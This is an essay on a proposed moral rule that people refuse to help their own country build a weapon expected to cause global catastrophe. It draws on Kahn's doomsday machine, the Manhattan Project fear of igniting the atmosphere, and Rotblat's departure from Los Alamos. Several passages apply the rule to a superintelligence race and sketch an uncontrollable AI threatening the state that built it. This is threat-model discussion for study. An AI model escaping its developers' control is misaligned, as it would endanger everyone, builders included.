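# When people should refuse to help their own country build a weapon expected to cause global catastrophe

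## What the rule says and when it applies

The refusal rule is a proposed moral rule that people should not help their own country build a weapon if the programme is expected to cause a global catastrophe and nobody knows how to prevent or contain it. The rule holds even when a rival country is building the same weapon. It applies first to scientists and engineers, because a programme cannot start without their skills, but also to the people who pay for, supply and manage the work.

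No philosopher, treaty or professional body has stated the rule in exactly these terms, and the people who come closest disagree about how far it goes. Any wording is therefore a reconstruction, and what it requires depends largely on its conditions. Physicists voiced parts of the rule in the 1940s, when they first had to ask whether a bomb could do more damage than its makers intended. Moral philosophers later took up related questions about nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. People have since revived the argument over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

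### The conditions

The rule covers national programmes, meaning weapons work that a state runs, funds or directs. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs. A private company that hurries to beat a foreign competitor and cites the national interest does not run a national programme, even if its product could be just as dangerous. The difference matters because the hardest objection to the rule is based on what people owe their country, and employees owe a company much less. Work done by companies could become a national programme, though. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most mental work as well as a capable person (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple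 Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). People who joined such a project would be working on a national programme.

The programme must also lead to a default catastrophe, meaning a global disaster that people should expect if the work continues as planned. This excludes unlikely accidents and deliberate misuse years later. For example, a new fighter aircraft could help start a world war through a long chain of blunders, but building fighter aircraft doesn't normally lead to one.

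Whether a weapon meets this condition depends a good deal on when the disaster would strike. A hydrogen bomb causes disaster only if someone uses it, and the people who build it can reasonably hope that their government never decides to. Other weapons may cause disaster when they are tested. Some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the first atomic explosion, which was a test, would ignite the atmosphere. With a third kind of weapon, building it is enough to risk disaster. Examples are a superintelligent system that its developers could not control and an engineered microbe that escaped from its laboratory. Workers on this third kind can't leave the moral question to whoever later decides on use, because the disaster doesn't depend on such a decision.

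A countermeasure is anything that would prevent or contain the disaster, such as a defence, a treatment, a reliable method of control or a stable threat of retaliation. The rule applies only while nobody knows of one, so a discovery can end the duty to refuse. Hoping that somebody will make the discovery in time is not enough. It is less obvious how much proof a proposed countermeasure needs. William Saunders, who worked for three years on safety teams at OpenAI, offers a useful scale in *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay about AI development. He ranks the evidence that a system is safe from mathematical proof at the top, through theory precise enough to calculate the risk, down to "vibes". A system ranks fairly low if it has behaved dangerously and its developers have patched that one behaviour without understanding it. Saunders considers that unacceptable where the possible harm is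 catastrophic, since developers who don't understand a fault cannot know how many similar faults remain.

The refusal rule applies only when the harm would reach the builder's own country, which separates it from ordinary objections to terrible weapons. A bomb that could kill only foreigners might be just as wrong to build. McMahan (1986), discussing whether nuclear destruction would be worse than Soviet domination, points out that the interests of Americans are not the only ones that count. But an argument against a bomb that threatens only foreigners has to rest on what its makers owe outsiders, and many people think they owe outsiders less than they owe their compatriots. If the weapon threatens everyone, the makers' own neighbours are among the likely victims.

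The physicist Max Tegmark had this in mind when he called a race to AGI a "suicide race" in response to the commission's proposal (Tegmark, 2024). In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more carefully for a similar conclusion. They observe that people who want their country to get superintelligence first assume that it could overpower a great power's armed forces. An AI that strong would also threaten the survival of the state that built it, if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so their argument shows that the harm would reach the builder but leaves open whether the harm is the default result.

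The last condition is that someone defends the programme with a race premise, the belief that a rival is close to building the same weapon and will finish unless one's own side gets there first. Racing means speeding up dangerous work or cutting its safeguards in order to finish before the rival. Saunders says the racer admits that an action would be bad for others but does it anyway, reasoning that the world would be better off if the racer won. Under the refusal rule, this is not a sufficient reason. A person can accept the rule without thinking that the rival is harmless.

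The race premise is also a factual claim that can be false. Saunders warns against racing an imagined rival, and wants anyone who invokes a Chinese AI programme to rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American who refuses to race gives up less than people usually argue. The rule is also meant for the harder case, in which the race premise is true.

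### The doomsday machine and radar

The best-known weapon of this sort is imaginary. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, supposed that about $10 billion would buy a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. In Kahn's text, reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), the owner buries the device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connects it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device. Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) calls it a "stay-at-home" weapon because nobody would have to carry it to a target. Kahn thought he could design one that would take ten years to produce and cost relatively little, according to his former colleague Daniel Ellsberg in a book excerpt that WTTW published.

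Kahn did not want anyone to build the machine. He thought that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable (Wohlstetter 2010, in *Herman Kahn*, a collection of highlights from his work). The machine meets the first few criteria very well, and Kahn called it close to ideal for deterring a direct attack, leaving aside coding errors. It fails on control, because a single failure of deterrence "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Putting a person in charge of the trigger would not have satisfied him either, since a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the world. He also expected a race, with the Soviet Union rushing to build its own.

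Kahn was surprised by how widely people agreed with him. He had worried that some colonel would hear about the idea and write up a requirement for it, but nobody did. He judged that most decision-makers, if they had to choose, would rather accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine. He thought this was partly because they were repelled by a device "aimed at their own population".

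Kahn's machine does not strictly meet every condition of the refusal rule. It would be a national programme, it would kill its builders, and a race premise would be easy to add. But the machine is meant to ensure that nobody dares to set it off. If the threat worked, the default result would be a tense peace, with a small chance each year of the end of the world. The rule would clearly apply if the machine had no sensors or computer and went off soon after its makers finished it. It would then provide essentially no deterrence, and the race premise would fail because the country that finished first would gain nothing and be destroyed sooner. Much of the present dispute over superintelligence is about which of these two machines it resembles more.

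Radar differs from a doomsday machine because it helps a country see enemy aircraft sooner and protect its people from them, and neither country is destroyed if a rival builds it too. An engineer who refuses to work on radar leaves fellow citizens more exposed without preventing a catastrophe. If the country is wrong to think it is in a race, little harm follows, since it ends up with a defence it needed less urgently than it thought. Plenty of military work falls between radar and the doomsday machine, and a defensive purpose is not enough to show that the work is acceptable, because a defence can also make it safer for its owner to attack.

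Loyalty is usually a reason to do defence work, as the radar example shows. Citizens depend on one another for protection, and people with rare skills can protect those who have none. Someone who accepts that protection but leaves the unpleasant work to others seems to be free-riding. Philosophers call such obligations special duties because people owe them to their own country or fellow citizens rather than to people in general. But this reasoning holds only if the weapon makes fellow citizens safer. If the weapon would kill them as well, a special duty to protect them becomes a reason to refuse. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, adds that a state can lose its claim to loyalty. In Kenny's view, a country that had waged a one-sided nuclear war would deserve no more loyalty than Hitler's Germany did. This separate argument concerns what a state does to its enemies, so it would hold even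 if the state itself survived unharmed.

### How strict the rule is

People who accept the conditions can still disagree about how strict the rule should be. They can treat it as absolute, apply it only above a certain level of risk, or make it depend on what rivals do.

An absolute rule, or moral bar, forbids an act even when breaking the rule seems likely to do more good. The usual example is political assassination. Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?* gives two reasons for refusing to assassinate even a very bad elected leader. First, the would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. Second, even an assassin who is right should hold back, because far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than actually are, and a society in which they all act on their forecasts will fall apart. Both reasons apply fairly well to catastrophic weapons, because the builders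 on each side of a race tend to believe that theirs is the responsible side.

Some scientists have made promises of this absolute kind. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which three other American organisations also put their names to, commits its signatories "never to participate" in work on nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The pledge is broader than the refusal rule because it rules out even helping to maintain an old warhead that will most likely sit in storage until someone dismantles it. A person could therefore hold the refusal rule absolutely and still not sign. That person would have to refuse even when a reckless rival was about to finish and joining the programme really would reduce the danger.

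A risk limit avoids that result by setting the highest probability of global catastrophe that a person would accept before stopping. This version of the rule applies well before catastrophe becomes the expected outcome. Discussing the first atomic test, Saunders says that a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing about eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average. Wohlstetter records similar caution among the people Kahn consulted, most of whom preferred a nuclear force that a clever enemy could defeat to an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of starting a war by accident.

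A risk limit is hard to apply because nobody has a good way to measure the risk of a weapon that doesn't exist yet, and people under pressure can argue the estimate down. Requiring benefits to far exceed harms only partly helps. Saunders first suggested that benefits might have to be ten times the harms. A reader commented on *Principles for the AGI Race* that this would cripple many responsible actors, but allowed that it might still be a good policy. Saunders then dropped the tenfold figure for risks of this size and proposed something like 95% confidence that the action does more good than harm. Unlike a risk limit, this standard doesn't cap the chance of disaster, so a decision could meet it while carrying far more than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

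The conditional version asks people to refuse as long as others do too, or as long as refusing does not let someone who won't refuse win. Astral Codex Ten defends such an exception with the example of Ukraine, which would help the world by abolishing its army if every country did the same, but would be mad to do it alone. The same essay concludes that supporting the least irresponsible AI company probably isn't morally prohibited, since so many people already support the others. It concedes that this argument would also seem to justify taking a job as a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard.

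Applying the exception to the refusal rule raises a further problem. Ukraine keeps its army because the army can protect it, but a country that copies its rival's doomsday weapon gets no such protection and creates a second programme that could end in disaster. So the exception is strongest for weapons that a country could control and use as a deterrent, and weak for those that would destroy their builder by default.

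Another way to deal with rivals is to ask scientists on all sides to stop. In 1995 the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos during the war, called on "all scientists in all countries" to stop work on further nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The Federation of American Scientists endorsed the call in its *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the first time in its fifty years that it had asked scientists to stop such work. Bethe did not make anyone's refusal conditional on the other side refusing too, but if scientists everywhere had followed his call, no country would have fallen behind.

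### What counts as assisting, and what counts as refusing

Disarmament law has the most developed account of what counts as assistance. Since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, treaties that ban a type of weapon outright have also forbidden states to help others acquire it, as Casey-Maslen explains in *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2018). These clauses bind states, so they can guide an individual conscience only by analogy, but the analogy is a good one. *The prohibition to assist, encourage or induce prohibited activities*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a legal commentary that counts money, technical know-how, specialised staff and help with concealment as assistance. Under the ICRC's own test, help counts if it would contribute significantly to the forbidden activity, even if it is neither essential nor direct. Remote or minimal contributions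 do not count. Casey-Maslen adds that supplying a key component is unlawful at least when the supplier knows what the buyer intends to do with it.

By that standard, a physicist who calculates the power of the explosion assists the programme, as do a manufacturer who knowingly sells it a vital part, an official who finds the money, and an administrator who recruits the staff. A cook in the laboratory canteen and an ordinary taxpayer probably don't. Basic research is harder to classify. The Los Alamos Study Group's pledge rules out any research that the signatory has "reason to believe" others will use for such weapons, and it includes a request that scientists look into the likely uses of their work. In a field such as microbiology or machine learning, where one result can have many uses, the pledge could rule out a great deal of research. The ICRC's test of significant contribution is narrower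 and more workable. Under that test, a scientist whom the programme could easily replace may still be assisting it, though whether being replaceable excuses the scientist is a separate question.

Refusing means withholding one's own help, for example by declining a job, resigning, stopping sales of parts or turning down a grant. Bethe described it as scientists "withholding their skills". People who refuse don't have to condemn everything they did before, or to stop the programme. Bethe continued to believe that the atomic bombing of Japan had saved lives. Similarly, Casey-Maslen writes that states may not assist a nuclear programme but have no duty under the treaty to impose disarmament on others.

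The rule does not permit leaking, sabotage or violence. People who refuse may explain their reasons publicly, petition their government or warn legislators through lawful channels. Leaking secret designs could help a rival or a terrorist group build the weapon they fear. Disclosing a hidden danger may sometimes be right, but that needs a separate argument. Saunders thinks that leaving is the safest course for employees who can no longer uphold their principles. Saunders also discusses sabotage as an alternative to a race, but would not condone it today, or by anyone other than a government. The case against violence is the same as the case against assassination. If people are wrong about the catastrophe, they will have killed their colleagues for nothing if they bombed the laboratory, whereas refusing to work will only have deprived their country of some workers for a time.

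## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project physicists seem to have been the first people to seriously consider whether a new weapon could destroy the world by accident. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met with about eight theorists at Berkeley, California. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. The group also considered a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission explosion would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a container of deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Edward Teller, one of the theorists, asked what the same heat would do to the air. When two nitrogen nuclei collide, they can turn into carbon and oxygen and release a lot of energy. If a bomb started that reaction in the air around it, its heat might ignite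 the next layer, and so on around the planet.

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, another member of the group, describes what happened next. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely. Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

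Compton took the idea more seriously. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes Compton's later recollection that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In an interview on Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton used the problem as one of his main arguments for giving the bomb theorists a separate place to work.

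Before anyone had done the calculation, the danger Teller raised met most of the conditions of the refusal rule. The Manhattan Project was a national programme, burning air would have killed Americans along with everyone else, nobody could have put the fire out, and the project's leaders believed that Germany was working on the same weapon. But ignition was never the expected outcome. Teller asked only whether it was possible, and Bethe didn't believe it from the start. Compton went further than the rule when he said he would give up the bomb over a mere chance of catastrophe. He never had to act on that remark, and he published it long after the calculation had given a reassuring result and the war was won.

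Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German test could also have ignited the atmosphere. An American refusal to build the bomb would not have removed that danger. Racing the Germans would have been no better, because whoever won would have ignited the atmosphere first. The most useful step would probably have been to warn the German physicists, but that would have meant telling an enemy about the American bomb.

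German leaders discussed a similar fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be controlled with certainty or might continue indefinitely, and got no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star", though he also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire and that he wouldn't live to see it. Speer published this about 25 years later, and he had little grasp of the physics. Air, water and ordinary rock contain far too little uranium to sustain a fission reaction. The fear did not stop the German bomb. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, attributes the weak German effort to the physicists' doubt that they could finish in time to affect the war.

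### The calculation

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who studied it in much more detail than Bethe had. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller issued their report in August 1946, more than a year after the first atomic explosion. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier, unpublished report in 1943, so the main argument probably predates the test, but the physicists may not have had every part of it by July 1945.

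The report compares the rate at which hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires the gas to be extremely hot. But the same heat speeds up the electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei, and most of this radiation passes straight through the air. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it.

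Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for example, that fast nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that every reaction would release the largest amount of usable energy then thought possible. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

The margin of safety shrank as the air got hotter. Konopinski and his co-authors defined a safety factor as the energy lost divided by the energy gained, so a fire could sustain itself only if the factor fell below 1. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb of the time would heat the surrounding air or water to only about one million degrees. Konopinski's team calculated that reaching the dangerous temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic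 metres. In such a large fireball, hot electrons would also pass energy to the escaping light that struck them, an effect called Compton scattering, and the air would cool even faster.

Bethe's 1946 article for general readers also addresses whether a bomb could ignite the oceans. Many scientists had asked him why the sun can sustain fusion if seawater can't. The sun is so big that its radiation takes a very long time to escape, which keeps its centre hot. A bomb would heat only a small volume of water, which would quickly lose its heat to the water around it. Ordinary hydrogen nuclei also react very rarely. Even at 20 million degrees, the temperature Bethe gave for the centre of an ordinary star, the star needs billions of years to use them up.

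Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and that unlimited spreading was even less likely. But they saw a distant possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might spread dangerous contamination worldwide. Because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

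Just before the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, saw a longer and brighter flash than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe told Horgan that the possibility never crossed his mind that morning, and that he worried only about whether a component he had helped design would work. That October Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had reasoned further beyond known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to exaggerate the earlier risk, but his letter suggests that not everyone at Los Alamos had been as sure as Bethe.

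Later work supported Bethe. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* says that Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reported in the 1970s that very cautious calculations had shown that igniting the air or sea was completely impossible. The physicists were right to go ahead as far as this danger was concerned, but it is harder to say how sure they could reasonably have been in 1945.

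### Three in a million

The most famous number in the story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck had interviewed Compton, who, according to the article, said he would have stopped the project if calculations had shown more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the explosion would vaporise the earth. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower and that the work continued.

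No known calculation could have produced this figure. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability in the 1946 report and no way to derive one from it. A safety factor of 1.6 compares energy lost with energy gained and doesn't translate into odds. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's number in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s, Bethe had replied that ignition was not a matter of probabilities because it was "simply impossible". He had been more cautious with the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee, telling it that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

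Whether Compton said it is also in doubt. Bethe believed that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent infers that Compton probably did say it, because he apparently never corrected the article, although it made him look like a man who had gambled with everyone's life. Bethe's account fits Kent's reading fairly well, since he told Horgan that Compton had never seen the detailed calculations and was still "spooked" years later.

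The remark about Nazi slavery is therefore fairly reliable, at least as Compton's memory of his own reaction, while the figure of three in a million is probably a guess that he or Buck added later. The two also conflict, because someone who would rather lose the war than run any chance of ending mankind shouldn't accept three chances in a million. The figure can still be useful as a risk limit, because it is specific enough for us to ask whether the calculation was reliable enough to support it.

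### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. A safety report estimates how likely a disaster is if the report's argument is sound. The person who has to decide also needs to allow for the chance that it isn't. The full probability has two parts:

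P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the physicists' argument in 1945 showed ignition to be impossible, so the first part is zero. Suppose also that the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it was flawed, there was a 1% chance that the air would burn. Multiplying the two gives a risk of ten in a million, more than three times the limit attributed to Compton. To meet that limit, the physicists would have needed to reduce the chance of a serious flaw to about 3 in 10,000.

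These inputs are only illustrative, and the 1% is particularly hard to defend because nobody knows how to estimate it. Better evidence exists on how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff gave the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time, even though a mistake could kill a patient. Physicists checking a bomb have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but they are unlikely to be thousands of times more reliable.

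A correct calculation can also rest on a bad model. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the explosion reached 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it supplied much of the energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues classify this as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the underlying theory but left out an important reaction.

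Ord finds Castle Bravo troubling because its designers had spent longer on their prediction, and knew more about fusion, than the physicists who had cleared the first atomic test. An error of the same size in the energy gained from nitrogen would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier group, because the Castle Bravo team was trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues had deliberately overestimated the danger. Their safety factor fell to 1.6 only at temperatures about 100,000 times higher than a bomb could produce in air. Bethe also argued separately that the elements in air and water are common in stars, so if they burned easily the stars would already have used them up. He considered this only supporting evidence, since his knowledge of the temperatures inside stars was theoretical.

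One objection to the formula is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of checking can bring the risk down to zero, and the method seems to forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that a second argument of this kind reduces the remaining doubt as long as it does not share the weaknesses of the first. They add that the method gives no reason to worry about dropping a pencil. No plausible mechanism connects a falling pencil with the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause a disaster. Another objection is that a flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than the estimate. That is fair for moderate risks, but when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher.

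A check is reliable only if the people doing it are free to find a mistake. Wartime secrecy kept outside experts away from the atmospheric calculation, and the people who checked it strongly wanted their country to have a bomb. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping, and asked another group of its own physicists to work through the problem separately. Either would have cost little compared with the rest of the Manhattan Project. Bethe thought any improved bomb would need a detailed new check before its test, since a different design could make the old assumptions wrong.

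### What limit could be defended

Judged by expected deaths, Compton's limit was not reckless. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war was killing many more people than that every day, so a weapon that shortened it by even a day or two might have saved more than 7,000 lives.

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that ten million billion people could still live on Earth. If all of them count, a risk at Compton's limit equals an expected loss of 30 billion lives, far more than any wartime benefit could offset. Häggström is wary of arguments that multiply a tiny probability by a huge number, and he thinks the deaths of people now alive are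 reason enough for caution.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, rejected this sort of arithmetic. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that people may gamble with their own lives, and that a statesman may even risk the nation's existence to avert a terrible evil, but that nobody may stake the existence of humanity as a whole. Compton's remark about Nazi slavery expresses much the same view. Under Jonas's ban, nobody can justify going ahead by arguing under pressure that the probability is lower. But the ban is hard to apply because almost any act carries some risk. Häggström notes that even crossing a street could in principle start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The ban makes more sense if it applies only where there is a plausible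 mechanism for the disaster. Teller described one in his question, so the ban would have stopped work on the bomb in 1942 until the physicists had shown that the mechanism could not work.

If the limit has to be above zero, it should at least shrink as the possible disaster grows, which is the principle of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Kent tried to work out how low it should be for particle colliders, which some people feared might create an exotic form of matter that would consume the planet. He estimated that a risk of about one in a million billion per year would be consistent with the standards that already protect the public from radiation, without counting future generations. Compton's limit is about three billion times higher. Part of the gap is reasonable, since delaying a physics experiment does little harm, while delaying the weapon might have lost the war. But scientists have also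 been careless about such limits in peacetime. Kent reports that one group assessing an American collider ruled out only risks above 1 in 5,000 and first said this left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the comment after he objected. Kent advises agreeing on the limit well before the experiment and leaving the assessment to experts who have no stake in it.

Other people would accept far more risk than Compton. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, and put his own at 2%. This is nearly 7,000 times Compton's limit. He argues that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save it from some of them. An argument like this could justify a high limit, but only if the other threats are large and the technology would reduce them.

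Häggström's main objection is that accepted risks add up. A company that considers a 2% risk tolerable for one new AI model would presumably consider it tolerable for the next, and so would its competitors. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive. The objection doesn't apply to every repeated risk. Once one nuclear bomb had failed to ignite the air, another of the same design was almost certain to fail too, because the physics was the same. Only a much hotter or larger bomb raised the question again. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, and counting a new risk of three in a million for each, about 0.6% in total, would therefore overstate the danger. Risks do add up when each step brings a new danger, as a more capable AI system might. In that case a risk limit has to cover the whole series of decisions, including those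 of rivals, and the person making the first decision rarely knows how many will follow.

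## Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos, 1944

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. He had agreed to work on the project only because Germany might build one. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who quit Los Alamos for moral reasons during the war. His reasons did not include a fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the world.

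### Why he joined and why he left

Early in 1939 Rotblat found that uranium nuclei release neutrons when they split. Those neutrons could split more nuclei, and he realised that the resulting chain reaction might make a bomb. The Independent quotes him as writing that his first reflex was to "put the whole thing out of my mind". That spring he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In August he went back to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on such a weapon. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with his rough calculations. He would not tell Rotblat what to do, but said he would not do the work himself. Rotblat described this conversation to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

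Rotblat overcame his doubts after Germany invaded Poland, days after he returned to England. He reasoned that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so Hitler's enemies needed one too. Rotblat did not want anyone to use the bomb, "not even against the Germans", he wrote in a 1985 essay partly reprinted in *leaving manhatten project* (2005). In November 1939 he took the idea to Chadwick. Their experiments in Liverpool contributed to a British report that helped persuade the Americans to go ahead, according to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*.

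When Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944, he was struck by the size of the American effort. Even with intact factories and enormous resources, the Americans had not yet solved some basic problems, so he thought it unlikely that Germany could build a bomb while fighting a war. Still, he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Chadwick once asked him to assess intelligence about strange German structures on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium, which some suspected were meant to fire radioactive material at London. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not have made enough of the material to do any damage.

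In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from his 1985 essay, Rotblat writes that Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to listen to the BBC news and warned him of a nuclear arms race between East and West.

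The story about Groves rests on Rotblat's own recollection, and his wording varied. In the essay he gave only the general meaning of Groves's remark. He told Sherwin that subduing the Russians was "one purpose" of the project, but in a 1986 interview that the Department of Energy quotes, he said "the whole purpose". The difference matters because a bomb with several purposes might still have been needed against Germany. The historian Barton Bernstein questioned whether Rotblat remembered the remark accurately. The historian Wellerstein, in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012), finds it believable but a little "too perfect". The remark does fit Groves's sworn testimony in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after taking charge.

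Whatever Groves said, Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. Shortly before his death, he told a writer for The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany. Chadwick, who had moved to Washington, brought him that news on a visit to Los Alamos, which Rotblat dated to October 1944. The date surprised Sherwin, because Alsos, the Allied mission that investigated German nuclear research, found its direct evidence later that year. Rotblat answered that Chadwick had access to earlier intelligence. The Department of Energy dates the conversation to November, so Rotblat may have been off by a few weeks. All the accounts agree that he asked to leave soon after hearing the news.

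### The dossier, the ban and the missing box

Chadwick warned Rotblat that his departure would cause trouble with the Americans, and it did. Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, showed Chadwick a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed him for months. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting a woman in Santa Fe, but he had Chadwick's permission and said he met her only because she was in distress. The agents had also invented conversations, and Rotblat could prove that he had been elsewhere on the dates they gave. De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless.

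He nevertheless forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, and security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he did. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, who had been too ill to leave Poland with him in 1939. This was partly true, since he had heard nothing of her for years. He learned in 1945 that the Nazis had murdered her. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing his real reason, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He leaked nothing, so he stayed within the limits of the refusal rule. But the ban kept his example from influencing anyone else at Los Alamos.

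On the way home Rotblat lost a box of his research notes and letters. Chadwick had helped him put it on a train from Washington to New York, and it was gone when he arrived a few hours later. Some people suspect de Silva took it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Rotblat said the box held all his documents and that he never got it back. But the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge has many of his personal papers from Los Alamos, which is hard to reconcile with his story. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports that the papers contradict parts of his account.

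A more serious doubt is whether Rotblat left entirely by choice. Wellerstein reports that Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, argues that Chadwick pushed him out. French scientists on the project wanted to return to Paris and see their former chief, a known Communist, and Groves feared that they would take secrets with them. Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. But Wellerstein adds that the dispute surfaced in December 1944. If Rotblat remembered the dates even roughly, he had already asked to leave by then.

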